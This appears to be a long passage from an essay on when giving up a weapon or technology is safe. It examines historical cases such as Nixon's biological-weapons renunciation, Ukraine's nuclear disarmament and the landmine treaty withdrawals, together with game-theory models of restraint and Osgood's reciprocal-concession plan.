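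The Vietnam War was a closer test of what Einstein said about prisons. Lawrence Baskir and William Strauss, who worked on President Ford's clemency programme, estimated that 570,000 American men broke the draft laws, about 2% of those of draft age. Only 3,250 went to prison. Einstein was right that a government would not lock up so many people, but it didn't have to, because it could still find enough soldiers to fight for eight years. Quisling was in a weaker position because most of Norway's teachers refused at once.

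Einstein stopped advising people to refuse military service after Hitler came to power in January 1933. That summer, a pacifist asked him to support two Belgians imprisoned for refusing to serve. Einstein replied that if he were Belgian he would now serve cheerfully, to help save European civilisation. He argued that Germany was preparing for war and that its neighbours had to be able to defend themselves. He hoped that refusal might become useful again in better times. Many pacifists accused him of betraying them.

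His change of mind fits Sharp's theory. A Belgian conscript could withhold his service from Belgium, which needed it, but he had nothing that Hitler needed. The conscript's refusal would have put pressure only on his own government, and Hitler would have welcomed it.

### What a technologist can withhold

Many people who refuse to build a dangerous technology are in the Belgian conscript's position, because they can withhold their work from their own side, but the rival they fear doesn't depend on it. Google needed the employees who objected to Project Maven, but the Pentagon did not. A company that stops building AI takes nothing from a competitor that has its own engineers and computers. If the competitor wants the company's customers, stopping even helps the competitor, much as the Nazis would have been glad to see Germany's Jews leave.

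Refusal puts pressure on a rival that depends on the refuser's labour, materials or consent. A manufacturer is in a strong position if the rival can't get its parts elsewhere. So are specialists the rival can't replace, as long as enough of them refuse together and can support themselves in the meantime. Someone with nothing to withhold can still try to persuade the people the rival relies on, such as its staff, suppliers or customers.

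Technology can also reduce how much rulers need other people. Quisling had to give in to the teachers because he had no other way to run his schools. If he could have put a machine in every classroom to teach whatever he wanted, their refusal would have put very little pressure on him.

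## States that gave up a weapon

A government that scraps a weapon does not stop its enemies from keeping or making their own. It then needs another way to defend itself, unless its enemies have some other reason to leave it alone.

Biological weapons provide the closest test of the critics' argument. In 1969 the United States gave them up without first getting a promise from anyone else. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes that programme as by far the largest and most sophisticated any nation has undertaken.

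### Why Nixon renounced biological weapons

The US Army had worked on germ weapons since the Second World War. According to *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the work had succeeded, after 25 years, by the time President Richard Nixon ended it. On 25 November 1969, in his *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon renounced all biological weapons that kill or incapacitate. The following February he also renounced toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its whole stock over the next three years.

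One reason was public anger. In March 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and critics objected to the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon's order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), required officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two separately. He could then give up biological weapons, which American forces were not using, and still keep the tear gas and herbicides in use in Vietnam.

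The military reasons for giving up germ weapons were stronger. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, a change in the wind can ruin an attack, and an epidemic may spread back to the side that started it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, favoured ending it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Nixon's aide Henry Kissinger, argued that germ weapons were dangerous to the United States because they were cheap. A country with a huge nuclear arsenal gained little from them and could lose a great deal if poorer countries learned from its research how to kill on the same scale.

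When Nixon gave up biological weapons, he kept other means of defense and retaliation. Scientists went on studying vaccines and ways to detect an attack, and they could still investigate offensive techniques if defenders needed to understand them. The armed forces kept chemical weapons for retaliation and, most importantly, thousands of nuclear weapons. Asked why he didn't keep a few germ weapons as a deterrent, Nixon replied, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em," as his speechwriter William Safire recalled the conversation.

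Britain had already given up its own biological weapons and was proposing a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) explains that the two superpowers then removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, making, stockpiling or transferring biological weapons, but gives no one the job of checking that they comply.

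### The secret Soviet expansion

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's germ weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven reserve factories could together have started making thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a 2012 history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, estimates that 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff worked on the programme over its 65 years.

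In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) tries to explain why Moscow did the opposite of Washington. Much of his answer concerns Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly told colleagues that the party would pay nothing for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure Ovchinnikov said this, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone to win the government's support.

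The Soviet government also claimed not to believe that Nixon had ended the American programme. The KGB told weapons scientists that the Americans were still developing weapons, and Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the Soviet programme, probably argued that they had merely moved the research into companies and universities. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that were being converted into cancer institutes, and complained that the visit was superficial. He had some reason for suspicion, since a building where scientists grow germs for a vaccine can look much like one where they grow them for a bomb. But Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended.

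The FBI and the American army used a double agent to feed Moscow false stories about chemical and biological research. They kept hinting at a secret germ weapons programme until 1971, well after Nixon had closed the real one. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as saying that the stories may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the stories had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

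The renunciation itself is hard to blame for the expansion. The Soviet programme dated from 1928, and by the late 1960s it was doing so badly that, according to one of its scientists, the military command considered closing it. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision may even have helped the Soviet officers who thought germ weapons pointless beside nuclear ones. Those officers lost to colleagues who said that the Americans were continuing in secret, and who would have had a better argument if that had been true.

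### What the renunciation cost the United States

The Soviet Union never used its germ weapons against the United States, and it would have struggled to do so for most of the Cold War. Zilinskas imagines Soviet planners hoping to spread smallpox or plague among Americans who survived a nuclear war. Leitenberg found that Soviet aircraft and bomblets could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, and he found no evidence of a germ warhead on an intercontinental missile. The likely targets were Europe and China.

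So America's allies were in more danger than Americans. But an American stock of anthrax would not have protected a German city from an epidemic caused by a Soviet attack. It could only have given NATO a second way to retaliate, in addition to nuclear weapons. Vaccines, antibiotics and better intelligence would have helped, and Nixon hadn't given up any of them. The United States failed to discover the scale of the Soviet programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a weapons institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Keeping the American weapons would not have corrected that intelligence failure.

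The Soviet programme gave Ovchinnikov's colleagues their genetics laboratories and gave the country a chance to surprise an enemy in war, but no such war came. Because the Soviet Union had signed the treaty, it couldn't threaten anyone with weapons it denied having, so, as Zilinskas points out, it gave up their value as a deterrent. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, all Soviet citizens. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it, but the military's own laboratories stayed closed to foreign inspectors, and Russian officials later denied everything.

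American weapons research probably harmed the United States more than giving it up did. Leitenberg observes that almost every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already visible in the American programme before 1969. American officials had carelessly published technical details of germ bomblets, which Soviet designers apparently copied. Meselson had worried that poor countries would learn from American work, but the Soviet Union learned the most from it.

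### Ukraine's nuclear weapons

Critics of disarmament cite Ukraine most often. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads, for long-range missiles and bombers, were on Ukrainian soil. These alone made up the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world. Thousands of smaller nuclear weapons were also there, and Russia had removed them by May 1992.

Ukrainian troops guarded the bases where the Soviet nuclear weapons were kept, but Ukraine could not fire the weapons because Moscow held the launch codes. The missiles had been built to hit the United States and were ill suited to targets in nearby Russia, although the bombers' cruise missiles might have been more useful. Ukraine had a large missile factory and good engineers, who might eventually have bypassed the electronic locks or made new warheads from the material in the old ones. But it had no plant for making or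 servicing warheads, and an attempt to take control of the weapons would have been hard to hide from the Russian officers on the bases.

In the summer of 1993 the American journal *Foreign Affairs* printed two articles on whether Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons. In *The Case for a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that it should. Russia was much stronger, had a long history of dominating Ukraine, and was already quarrelling with it over Crimea and the Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine couldn't afford an army big enough to hold Russia off, and no Western country would promise to fight for it. He concluded that only nuclear weapons could reliably keep the peace, and predicted that Ukraine would keep them whatever anyone else wanted.

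Steven Miller, a specialist in international security at Harvard, replied in *The Case Against a Ukrainian Nuclear Deterrent*. He argued that Ukraine would get a small, vulnerable force with poor systems of command, which might tempt Russia to destroy it in a crisis. The danger would be greatest at the start, while Ukraine was trying to take control of the weapons but could not yet use them. If Ukraine kept them, it would also lose Western support it badly needed, and the weapons would do little about the unrest in Crimea that seemed most likely to start a conflict.

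Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Its economy was collapsing, with prices rising about a hundredfold in 1993, and the United States and Russia offered money, debt relief and fuel for its nuclear power stations. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to consult if anyone questioned those commitments, and to go to the UN Security Council if someone threatened or attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons. The memorandum didn't oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine. The last warheads left the country in 1996.

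Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine, then invaded the whole country in February 2022. Mearsheimer was right that Russia was dangerous and that no Western government would send an army. Bill Clinton, who had pressed Ukraine to disarm, said in 2023 that he felt terrible about it, and that Ukrainians did not believe Russia would have invaded if Ukraine had kept its weapons.

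Nuclear weapons might have deterred Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They are best at deterring attacks like the drive on Kyiv, and nobody has tried to take the capital of a nuclear-armed state. It is less clear whether they would have prevented the seizure of Crimea in 2014. Soldiers without insignia took the peninsula within weeks and hardly fired a shot, and a threat to destroy Moscow in return would have been hard to believe. Britain's nuclear weapons did not stop Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands in 1982.

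Neither invasion tested Miller's main objection, which was about the 1990s. To have had a deterrent in 2022, Ukraine would first have had to take control of the weapons without provoking a Russian attack, then pay for them through an economic collapse and probably years of sanctions. Nobody can know whether it would have managed that. Ukraine could not simply have chosen a secure, working arsenal in 1994, although people usually compare the Ukraine that Russia invaded with one that had such an arsenal.

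Ukraine could have built a good conventional army when it gave up the warheads, but it let its forces decay instead. In March 2014 the acting defence minister told parliament that only about 6,000 of its infantry were ready to fight. By 2022 Ukraine had a far better army and Western weapons, and it drove the Russians back from Kyiv in about five weeks.

### South Africa and Libya

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then scrapped them all. It had made six bombs by 1989, when F. W. de Klerk became president and ordered an end to the programme. Engineers took the bombs apart, South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and in March 1993 de Klerk told the world what had happened. International inspectors then examined the records and the stock of uranium.

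South Africa's government had worried about Soviet-armed Cuban troops in Angola, but by 1989 they were leaving under a 1988 agreement. South Africa had the strongest army in the region, and no neighbour could have invaded it successfully. The bombs mainly prolonged its isolation. Some critics also suspect that de Klerk didn't want a black government to inherit the bombs. Either way, South Africa gave up a weapon it no longer needed, so its safety afterwards is very weak evidence that a country with a dangerous neighbour could safely do the same.

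Libya fared worse. In December 2003 its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the West. He had no nuclear bomb, but he had bought uranium-enrichment centrifuges, many still in their crates, and a weapon design from a Pakistani smuggling network. Western governments lifted sanctions, and oil companies returned.

In 2011 Libyans rebelled, NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces, and rebels killed him that October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already said in March that Libya's disarmament deal was "an invasion tactic to disarm the country". A nuclear bomb could not have stopped the uprising, but it might have made NATO hesitate. Gaddafi probably could not have had one by 2011, because his engineers had got so little of the equipment working. He had also hidden a stock of chemical shells from inspectors, which the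 government that replaced him found and declared.

For a dictator, surviving and keeping power are nearly the same thing, so Gaddafi's overthrow and death are a serious warning to other dictators. Ordinary Libyans gained from the end of sanctions, and it is hard to see how a nuclear-armed Gaddafi would have been better for them.

### Landmines on Russia's border

Anti-personnel landmines explode when someone steps on them or pulls a tripwire, and they can remain dangerous for decades after a war. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty bans them. Russia, China and the United States never joined, so every neighbour of Russia that joined gave up a weapon that its most likely enemy kept.

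Finland joined the Mine Ban Treaty in 2012. In *A Small Sacrifice for Security*, Majamaa (2017) notes that Finns overwhelmingly believed their defence plans depended on mines, but argues that the government joined anyway because it thought a strong international community also protected Finland. The government planned to buy other weapons to replace the mines.

Five states have now changed their minds. The dates they gave notice come from Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), and MAG, a mine-clearance charity, lists when the withdrawals took effect:

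| Country | Gave notice | Left the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls the withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The Baltic and Polish defence ministers had said in a joint statement that threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Finland's parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave. The country's defence minister called mines a defensive weapon that suits Finnish terrain (Counter-IED Report, *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*).

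They left in peacetime because a country must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when the six months end, the treaty binds it until the war is over. Ukraine, a member already at war, instead announced that it had "suspended" the treaty. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts all say the treaty doesn't allow this.

Finland gave up mines when it was outside NATO and took them back after joining, so its alliances can't explain the reversal. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From expendable to indispensable"), a study published by the Swedish Defence Research Agency (FOI) in November 2026, attributes the reversal mainly to what Finns learned about Russian strategy and tactics from the war in Ukraine. It also lists Finland's population and economy, and political changes in Finland and the United States. If the United States might not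 defend its allies, NATO is a weaker substitute for mines.

Humanitarian groups object that mines mostly hurt civilians. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84% of them were civilians. The five withdrawals didn't cause the rise, which ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria. Neither country has joined the treaty. The objection to the withdrawals concerns future harm. Finland plans to make a million mines, and Overton (2026), in *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines*, warns of civilian casualties and weaker protection in international law. Finland would presumably lay its mines on its own land, so Finns would have to live with any that its army failed to clear.

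There are military objections too. *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?*, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross in 1996, looked at 26 conflicts and found little evidence that the mines had decided any of them. A minefield also obstructs counterattacks by the army that laid it. FOI expects trouble between Finland and Sweden, which planned to fight side by side, because Sweden remains in the treaty and interprets it strictly. Members of the treaty have alternatives, since it allows mines aimed at vehicles and explosives that a soldier sets off by hand.

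These objections were more persuasive before Ukraine's counteroffensive of 2023, which stalled in deep Russian minefields. The Russians had combined anti-personnel mines with anti-tank mines, artillery, drones and trenches, so nobody can say how much the anti-personnel mines contributed, but they make clearing a path on foot slower and more dangerous for soldiers. For a small country that expects to be attacked, a few days' delay may matter a lot if allies arrive in that time.

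Even after the withdrawals, the treaty has 162 members. According to Global Rift, 94 countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 32 have cleared every known minefield on their territory. Most of these countries don't expect a large army to invade, and for them giving up mines has had few drawbacks and has saved many of their own people.

### Japan and the gun

In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin argued that Japan had abandoned a decisive weapon, the gun, and gradually gone back to the sword. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades Japan probably had more guns than any country in Europe. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gunmaking to a few places and ordered fewer and fewer guns. Perrin gave several reasons for the change, including the warriors' dislike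 of a weapon that let a farmer kill a swordsman. He was writing with nuclear weapons in mind and wanted to show that people can choose to give up a weapon they already have.

Historians of Japan have corrected much of this. The shoguns and regional lords kept their guns, and schools of gunnery flourished throughout the period. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) describes large numbers of guns in the villages, where farmers used them under licence to scare off or shoot the boar and deer that ate their crops. In some regions farmers owned more guns than the samurai did. Even so, farmers rarely used guns when they rioted, and the authorities rarely fired on the rioters.

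Japan gave up war rather than guns, which stopped improving because nobody needed better ones. The Tokugawa had defeated their rivals by 1615, and after crushing a rebellion in 1638 they fought no major war for more than two centuries. They held the lords' families hostage in the capital, limited each lord to one castle and banned large ships. This was coercion by a government strong enough to inspect its subjects, which is closer to Schmookler's order above the tribes than to one tribe's refusal. The sea also protected Japan, and no neighbour wanted to invade.

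In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near the capital with four warships, two of them steam-powered. He demanded that Japan open its ports, and returned with a larger fleet early the next year. The Japanese had shore cannon and plenty of muskets, but the designs were generations out of date. The shogun's government signed a treaty in March 1854, and within a few years Western powers had forced it to accept low tariffs and to exempt their citizens from Japanese courts.

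Perry wanted trade and supplies for ships, not land, so Japan had time to buy and copy modern weapons. It did so quickly enough to defeat Russia in 1905. Conquerors like those who reached the Chatham Islands in 1835 would not have given Japan fifty years to rearm.

### Four conditions

The cases differ on how useful the weapon was, whether anyone could see cheating, what other defence remained, and what the adversary wanted.

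| Case | Military usefulness | Could cheating be seen? | Other defence | Adversary's aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, germ weapons | Low for a nuclear power | No, the Soviet programme stayed largely hidden until 1989 | Nuclear weapons and large conventional forces | Global rivalry, but no wish for a nuclear war |
| Ukraine, nuclear weapons | Possibly high, but Moscow held the codes | Yes, Russia broke its promise openly | A decaying army and written assurances | Territory and control of the government |
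| South Africa, nuclear weapons | Low by 1989 | Yes, once inspectors had access | The region's strongest army | No enemy able to invade |
| Libya, nuclear and chemical programmes | Low, since it had no bomb | Partly, as Gaddafi hid some shells | A weak army and no committed ally | By 2011, Gaddafi's removal |
| Russia's neighbours, landmines | Moderate, for slowing infantry | Russia had made no promise to break | NATO and other weapons | They fear an invasion |
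| Japan, firearms | Low during the long peace | Yes, the shoguns watched the lords | The sea and the guns it kept | None until 1853, then access to ports |

Detecting cheating protects a country only if it or an ally can act on the discovery, so detection mattered less in these cases than arms-control experts usually assume. Soviet officials deceived the United States for nearly twenty years with little effect on American security, because Nixon had chosen a policy that was safe even if they cheated. Everyone saw Russia break its promise to Ukraine in 2014, but this made little difference because nobody was prepared to force the Russians out.

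Giving up a weapon was safest where the country had another way to do the same job. Nuclear weapons, for example, deterred a biological attack at least as well as biological weapons would have. A substitute has to work against the particular enemy. South Africa's army was more than enough for its neighbours but would have been hopeless against a superpower. A substitute also has to be ready in time, and Ukraine's army was not ready in 2014. A promise of help works as a substitute only if whoever made it is willing to keep it.

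If a country gets enough warning, the ability to rearm can partly make up for having no substitute for a weapon it gave up. Finland was already teaching conscripts to lay mines by February 2026, less than a month after leaving the mine-ban treaty (Rabechault, 2026, *In Finland's forests, soldiers re-learn how to lay anti-personnel mines*). But it had used the long warning from Russia's war in Ukraine. Ukraine had no comparable way to rearm after 1996, because nuclear warheads take years to make and an enemy would probably notice the attempt.

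### The cases people leave out

Both sides of this argument can find examples to support them. Critics of disarmament cite Ukraine and Libya, while supporters cite South Africa and the United States under Nixon. Ukraine was one of three former Soviet republics that gave up inherited nuclear weapons in the 1990s. Russia has not invaded Kazakhstan, though the two share a border of more than 7,000 km. Belarus became so dependent on Moscow that Russian troops attacked Ukraine from its territory in 2022, and Russia later announced that it had stationed nuclear weapons there. Three countries with such different histories are not enough to estimate how often Russia invades disarmed neighbours.

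Governments tend to give up weapons they don't need, which makes renunciation look safer than it would be for a country that depended on the weapon. South Africa disarmed when the threat was disappearing, and Nixon gave up a weapon his own defence secretary thought dispensable. The known examples can also make renunciation look less safe than it is, because a country that disarms and stays at peace soon drops out of the news. Sweden and Switzerland both studied building nuclear weapons during the Cold War, decided against it and were not attacked, but few people now count either as a success for abstention.

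Iraq destroyed its chemical and biological weapons after the Gulf War of 1991, but it did much of this in secret and kept poor records. The United States invaded in 2003, claiming that the weapons still existed. The invasion happened partly because Iraq couldn't, or wouldn't, prove that it had disarmed. Critics of disarmament could cite Iraq as a country that gave up its weapons and was invaded anyway, while supporters could say that it would have been safer if it had disarmed openly.

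Norway and Finland are a closer comparison than most because both are rich northern democracies in NATO that share a land border with Russia. Finland left the landmine treaty, while Norway stayed in. Russia has attacked neither country, but their positions still differ because Finland's border with Russia is more than six times as long as Norway's.

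## When a rival answers restraint with restraint

Most states that gave up a weapon had to be safe even if their enemies kept theirs. They would have run far less risk if they could have counted on rivals to reciprocate with similar restraint. Whether a rival has any reason to do so depends on what it would gain by going ahead alone.

### Three games

Suppose two rivals each decide whether to race for a dangerous technology or hold back, without first seeing the other's choice. The illustrative scores in this table show how well you do, and your rival faces the same ones.

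| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Race that ruins the winner too |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| You race, your rival holds back | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both race | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| You hold back, your rival races | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that your rival holds back. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back earns 3 if your rival also holds back and 0 if your rival races, so it earns 3*p* on average. Racing earns 5 if your rival holds back and 1 if your rival races, so it earns 5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, on average. This is higher for every *p*, so you do better by racing even if you are certain that your rival will hold back. Two selfish rivals therefore both race and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by holding back.

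The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, although any of them may run off after a hare. Mutual restraint is now the best result for both sides. Holding back earns 4*p* on average, and racing earns 3*p* + 2 × (1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so holding back is better when *p* is above two thirds. If you think there is a 60% chance that your rival will hold back, racing is better, because it earns 2.6 on average and holding back earns 2.4. Grace's invented arms race with an even chance of destroying both sides is also a stag hunt, with a threshold of 80%.

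In the last game, a side that wins the race suffers almost as much as if both had raced. Holding back earns 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, while racing earns *p*. Restraint is better even if the rival is sure to race.

These calculations apply when neither side can see the other's choice. If your rival can see you hold back before it decides, then in the stag hunt it does better by holding back too, because it gets 4 that way and 3 by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, it gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back, so holding back first just lets it exploit you.

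In practice, people often disagree about which game the rivals are playing. Two advisers can agree that an enemy is selfish but disagree about whether it would rather win the race or avoid it. In the 1980s the psychologist Scott Plous surveyed American senators. They thought mutual arms reductions would be best for their own country, but they believed Soviet leaders would most like to arm while the United States disarmed. If Soviet leaders thought the same in reverse, both sides most wanted mutual reductions, as in a stag hunt, but each believed the other had the preferences of a player in a prisoner's dilemma.

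### Playing the same game again

Rivals usually choose more than once. Suppose you and a rival play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with a 90% chance after each round that there will be another, so that you play ten rounds on average. Your rival holds back in the first round and then copies your previous move each time, a strategy called tit for tat. If you always race, you get 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 14, compared with 30 if you always hold back and get 3 every round.

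You may not know whether your rival will reciprocate restraint. If it always races, holding back once and then copying it earns you 9 points, compared with 10 for racing throughout. If it reciprocates, the same strategy earns you 16 points more than racing throughout. Restraint is therefore worth trying if the chance that your rival reciprocates is better than one in seventeen, or about 6%.

Repetition encourages restraint only if another round is likely. When the chance of one is below half, racing is the better choice even against a rival that would never forgive it. If a technology would let the winner disarm the loser for good, the rivals are playing a single round, even if they have a long history. Slow detection has a similar effect, because a side that cheats collects the 5 points for racing alone many times before its rival responds.

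### Osgood's plan

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way for superpowers that didn't trust each other to start such an exchange. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he said the arms race itself gave reason for hope, because the great powers had geared their systems to respond to each other's moves and might respond to a reduction as they did to a build-up.

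Under the plan, a government begins with a step small enough that it stays safe even if the rival does nothing in return. It keeps its nuclear deterrent and enough conventional forces to defend itself, because a country must feel secure to take limited risks. It announces each step in advance, describes it as part of a lasting policy, and invites the rival to respond. Otherwise, the rival might mistake the step for a budget cut or suspect a trick. The rival can choose its own concession, since two countries rarely have the same weapons to spare.

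The government then takes the step on the date it gave, whether or not the rival has promised anything. A step that depends on a promise is only an offer to negotiate, which the superpowers had already made many times. The rival must be able to check that the step has happened, because otherwise it has only the government's word. Osgood also wanted the steps to vary in kind and place, so that they would not keep weakening the same part of the country's defences.

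The government keeps taking conciliatory steps for some time even if the rival doesn't respond, because a suspicious rival may need to see several before it trusts them. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation*, which recommends the plan as an alternative to escalation in Ukraine, describes the first steps as small, conciliatory and unilateral. If the rival reciprocates, the steps get bigger. If it tries to take advantage, the government resists that move and returns to smaller steps.

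The main weakness of Osgood's plan is that its first steps have to be small to be safe. A rival may reasonably ignore a concession that doesn't weaken the side making it, or respond by scrapping something it was about to scrap anyway. If both sides give up worthless weapons, it's hard to tell whether either has influenced the other.

### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The first long pause in nuclear testing began with a unilateral announcement on 31 March 1958, when the Soviet Union said it would stop its tests and asked the United States and Britain to do the same. The Soviets had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were about to begin one. Both the United States and Britain kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed on 30 September.

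Meanwhile President Dwight Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban were due to open in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue not to test for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped too. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested no nuclear weapons for almost three years, although no treaty bound them and they couldn't inspect one another's territory.

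At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing. By early November it had set off more than fifty explosions, including the largest in history, equivalent to about 50 million tons of TNT. It must have prepared for months while its diplomats were still negotiating. The Americans resumed underground tests in mid-September but did not start a series of atmospheric tests until the following April.

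Several things might explain the Soviet decision. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall in August, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted to look strong. France, an American ally, had been testing since February 1960. Soviet designers also had new warheads to try. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who had done most to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, opposed new tests. *Sakharov in His Own Words* (Eisenhower and Sagdeev, 1990) quotes Khrushchev's retort that he would be "a jellyfish and not chairman of the Council of Ministers" if he listened to people like Sakharov.

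In November 1958 Eisenhower showed the patience that Osgood would later recommend, which is probably why the moratorium survived its first week. The pause spared people three years of fallout. But the side that planned to end the pause could prepare in secret, which gave it a lead of several months over the other. In March 1962 President John F. Kennedy said that Americans had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

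### Kennedy's halt in 1963

Fifteen months later, Kennedy made a very similar offer in a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. He said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. He could offer this without inspectors because fallout from an atmospheric test drifts across borders, where other countries can detect it. Underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes, and talks on a complete ban had stalled over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow.

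Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the government stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. On 20 June the two countries agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". Khrushchev said on 2 July that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished within ten days, and ministers from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It came into force on 10 October.

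The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in 1967 that these exchanges had tested ideas like Osgood's and largely confirmed them. The timing is consistent with his view, but some of the Soviet replies were already in progress before Kennedy spoke. Khrushchev had accepted the idea of a hotline in the spring, and Kennedy announced in the speech itself that Khrushchev had agreed to receive Western negotiators. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and the Soviet Union was quarrelling openly with China. Western governments had been offering a ban on atmospheric tests since 1959, and Sakharov had pressed the Soviet government to accept one.

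Both sides could also stop atmospheric testing without giving up much. Each had completed a huge series of these tests in 1962 and expected to continue underground. Both tested more weapons after the treaty than before it. Kennedy's announcement probably sped up the agreement and made it easier for Khrushchev to defend to his colleagues. The treaty did little to slow the arms race, but it sharply reduced radioactive fallout.

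### Bush, Gorbachev and the withdrawals of 1991

The exchange of 1991 involved far more weapons. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He ended the round-the-clock alert of American bombers and invited the Soviet Union to respond.

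The Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, replied on 5 October. He promised to destroy nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and the warheads of tactical missiles, to remove tactical weapons from ships, and to take bombers off alert. He added steps that Bush had not asked for, including a year without nuclear tests. Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended the Soviet promises in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. The two sides withdrew many thousands of warheads from service within a few years. A treaty covering the same weapons would probably not have been finished before the Soviet Union broke up.

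Both governments had strong reasons to bring these weapons home. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and officials in both Washington and Moscow feared that warheads scattered across a collapsing country would fall into the wrong hands. Most of the American short-range weapons in Europe could hit only countries that were no longer enemies. Bush's announcement let Gorbachev act quickly without seeming to surrender, but it might have achieved much less with a different Soviet leader or a stable Soviet Union.

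In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to join him. Ronald Reagan's administration called the offer propaganda and kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its own tests in February 1987. The halt was public, lasted eighteen months and included an explicit invitation, so it satisfied many of Osgood's rules. It failed because the American government wanted to test new weapons more than it wanted the Soviet Union to stop.

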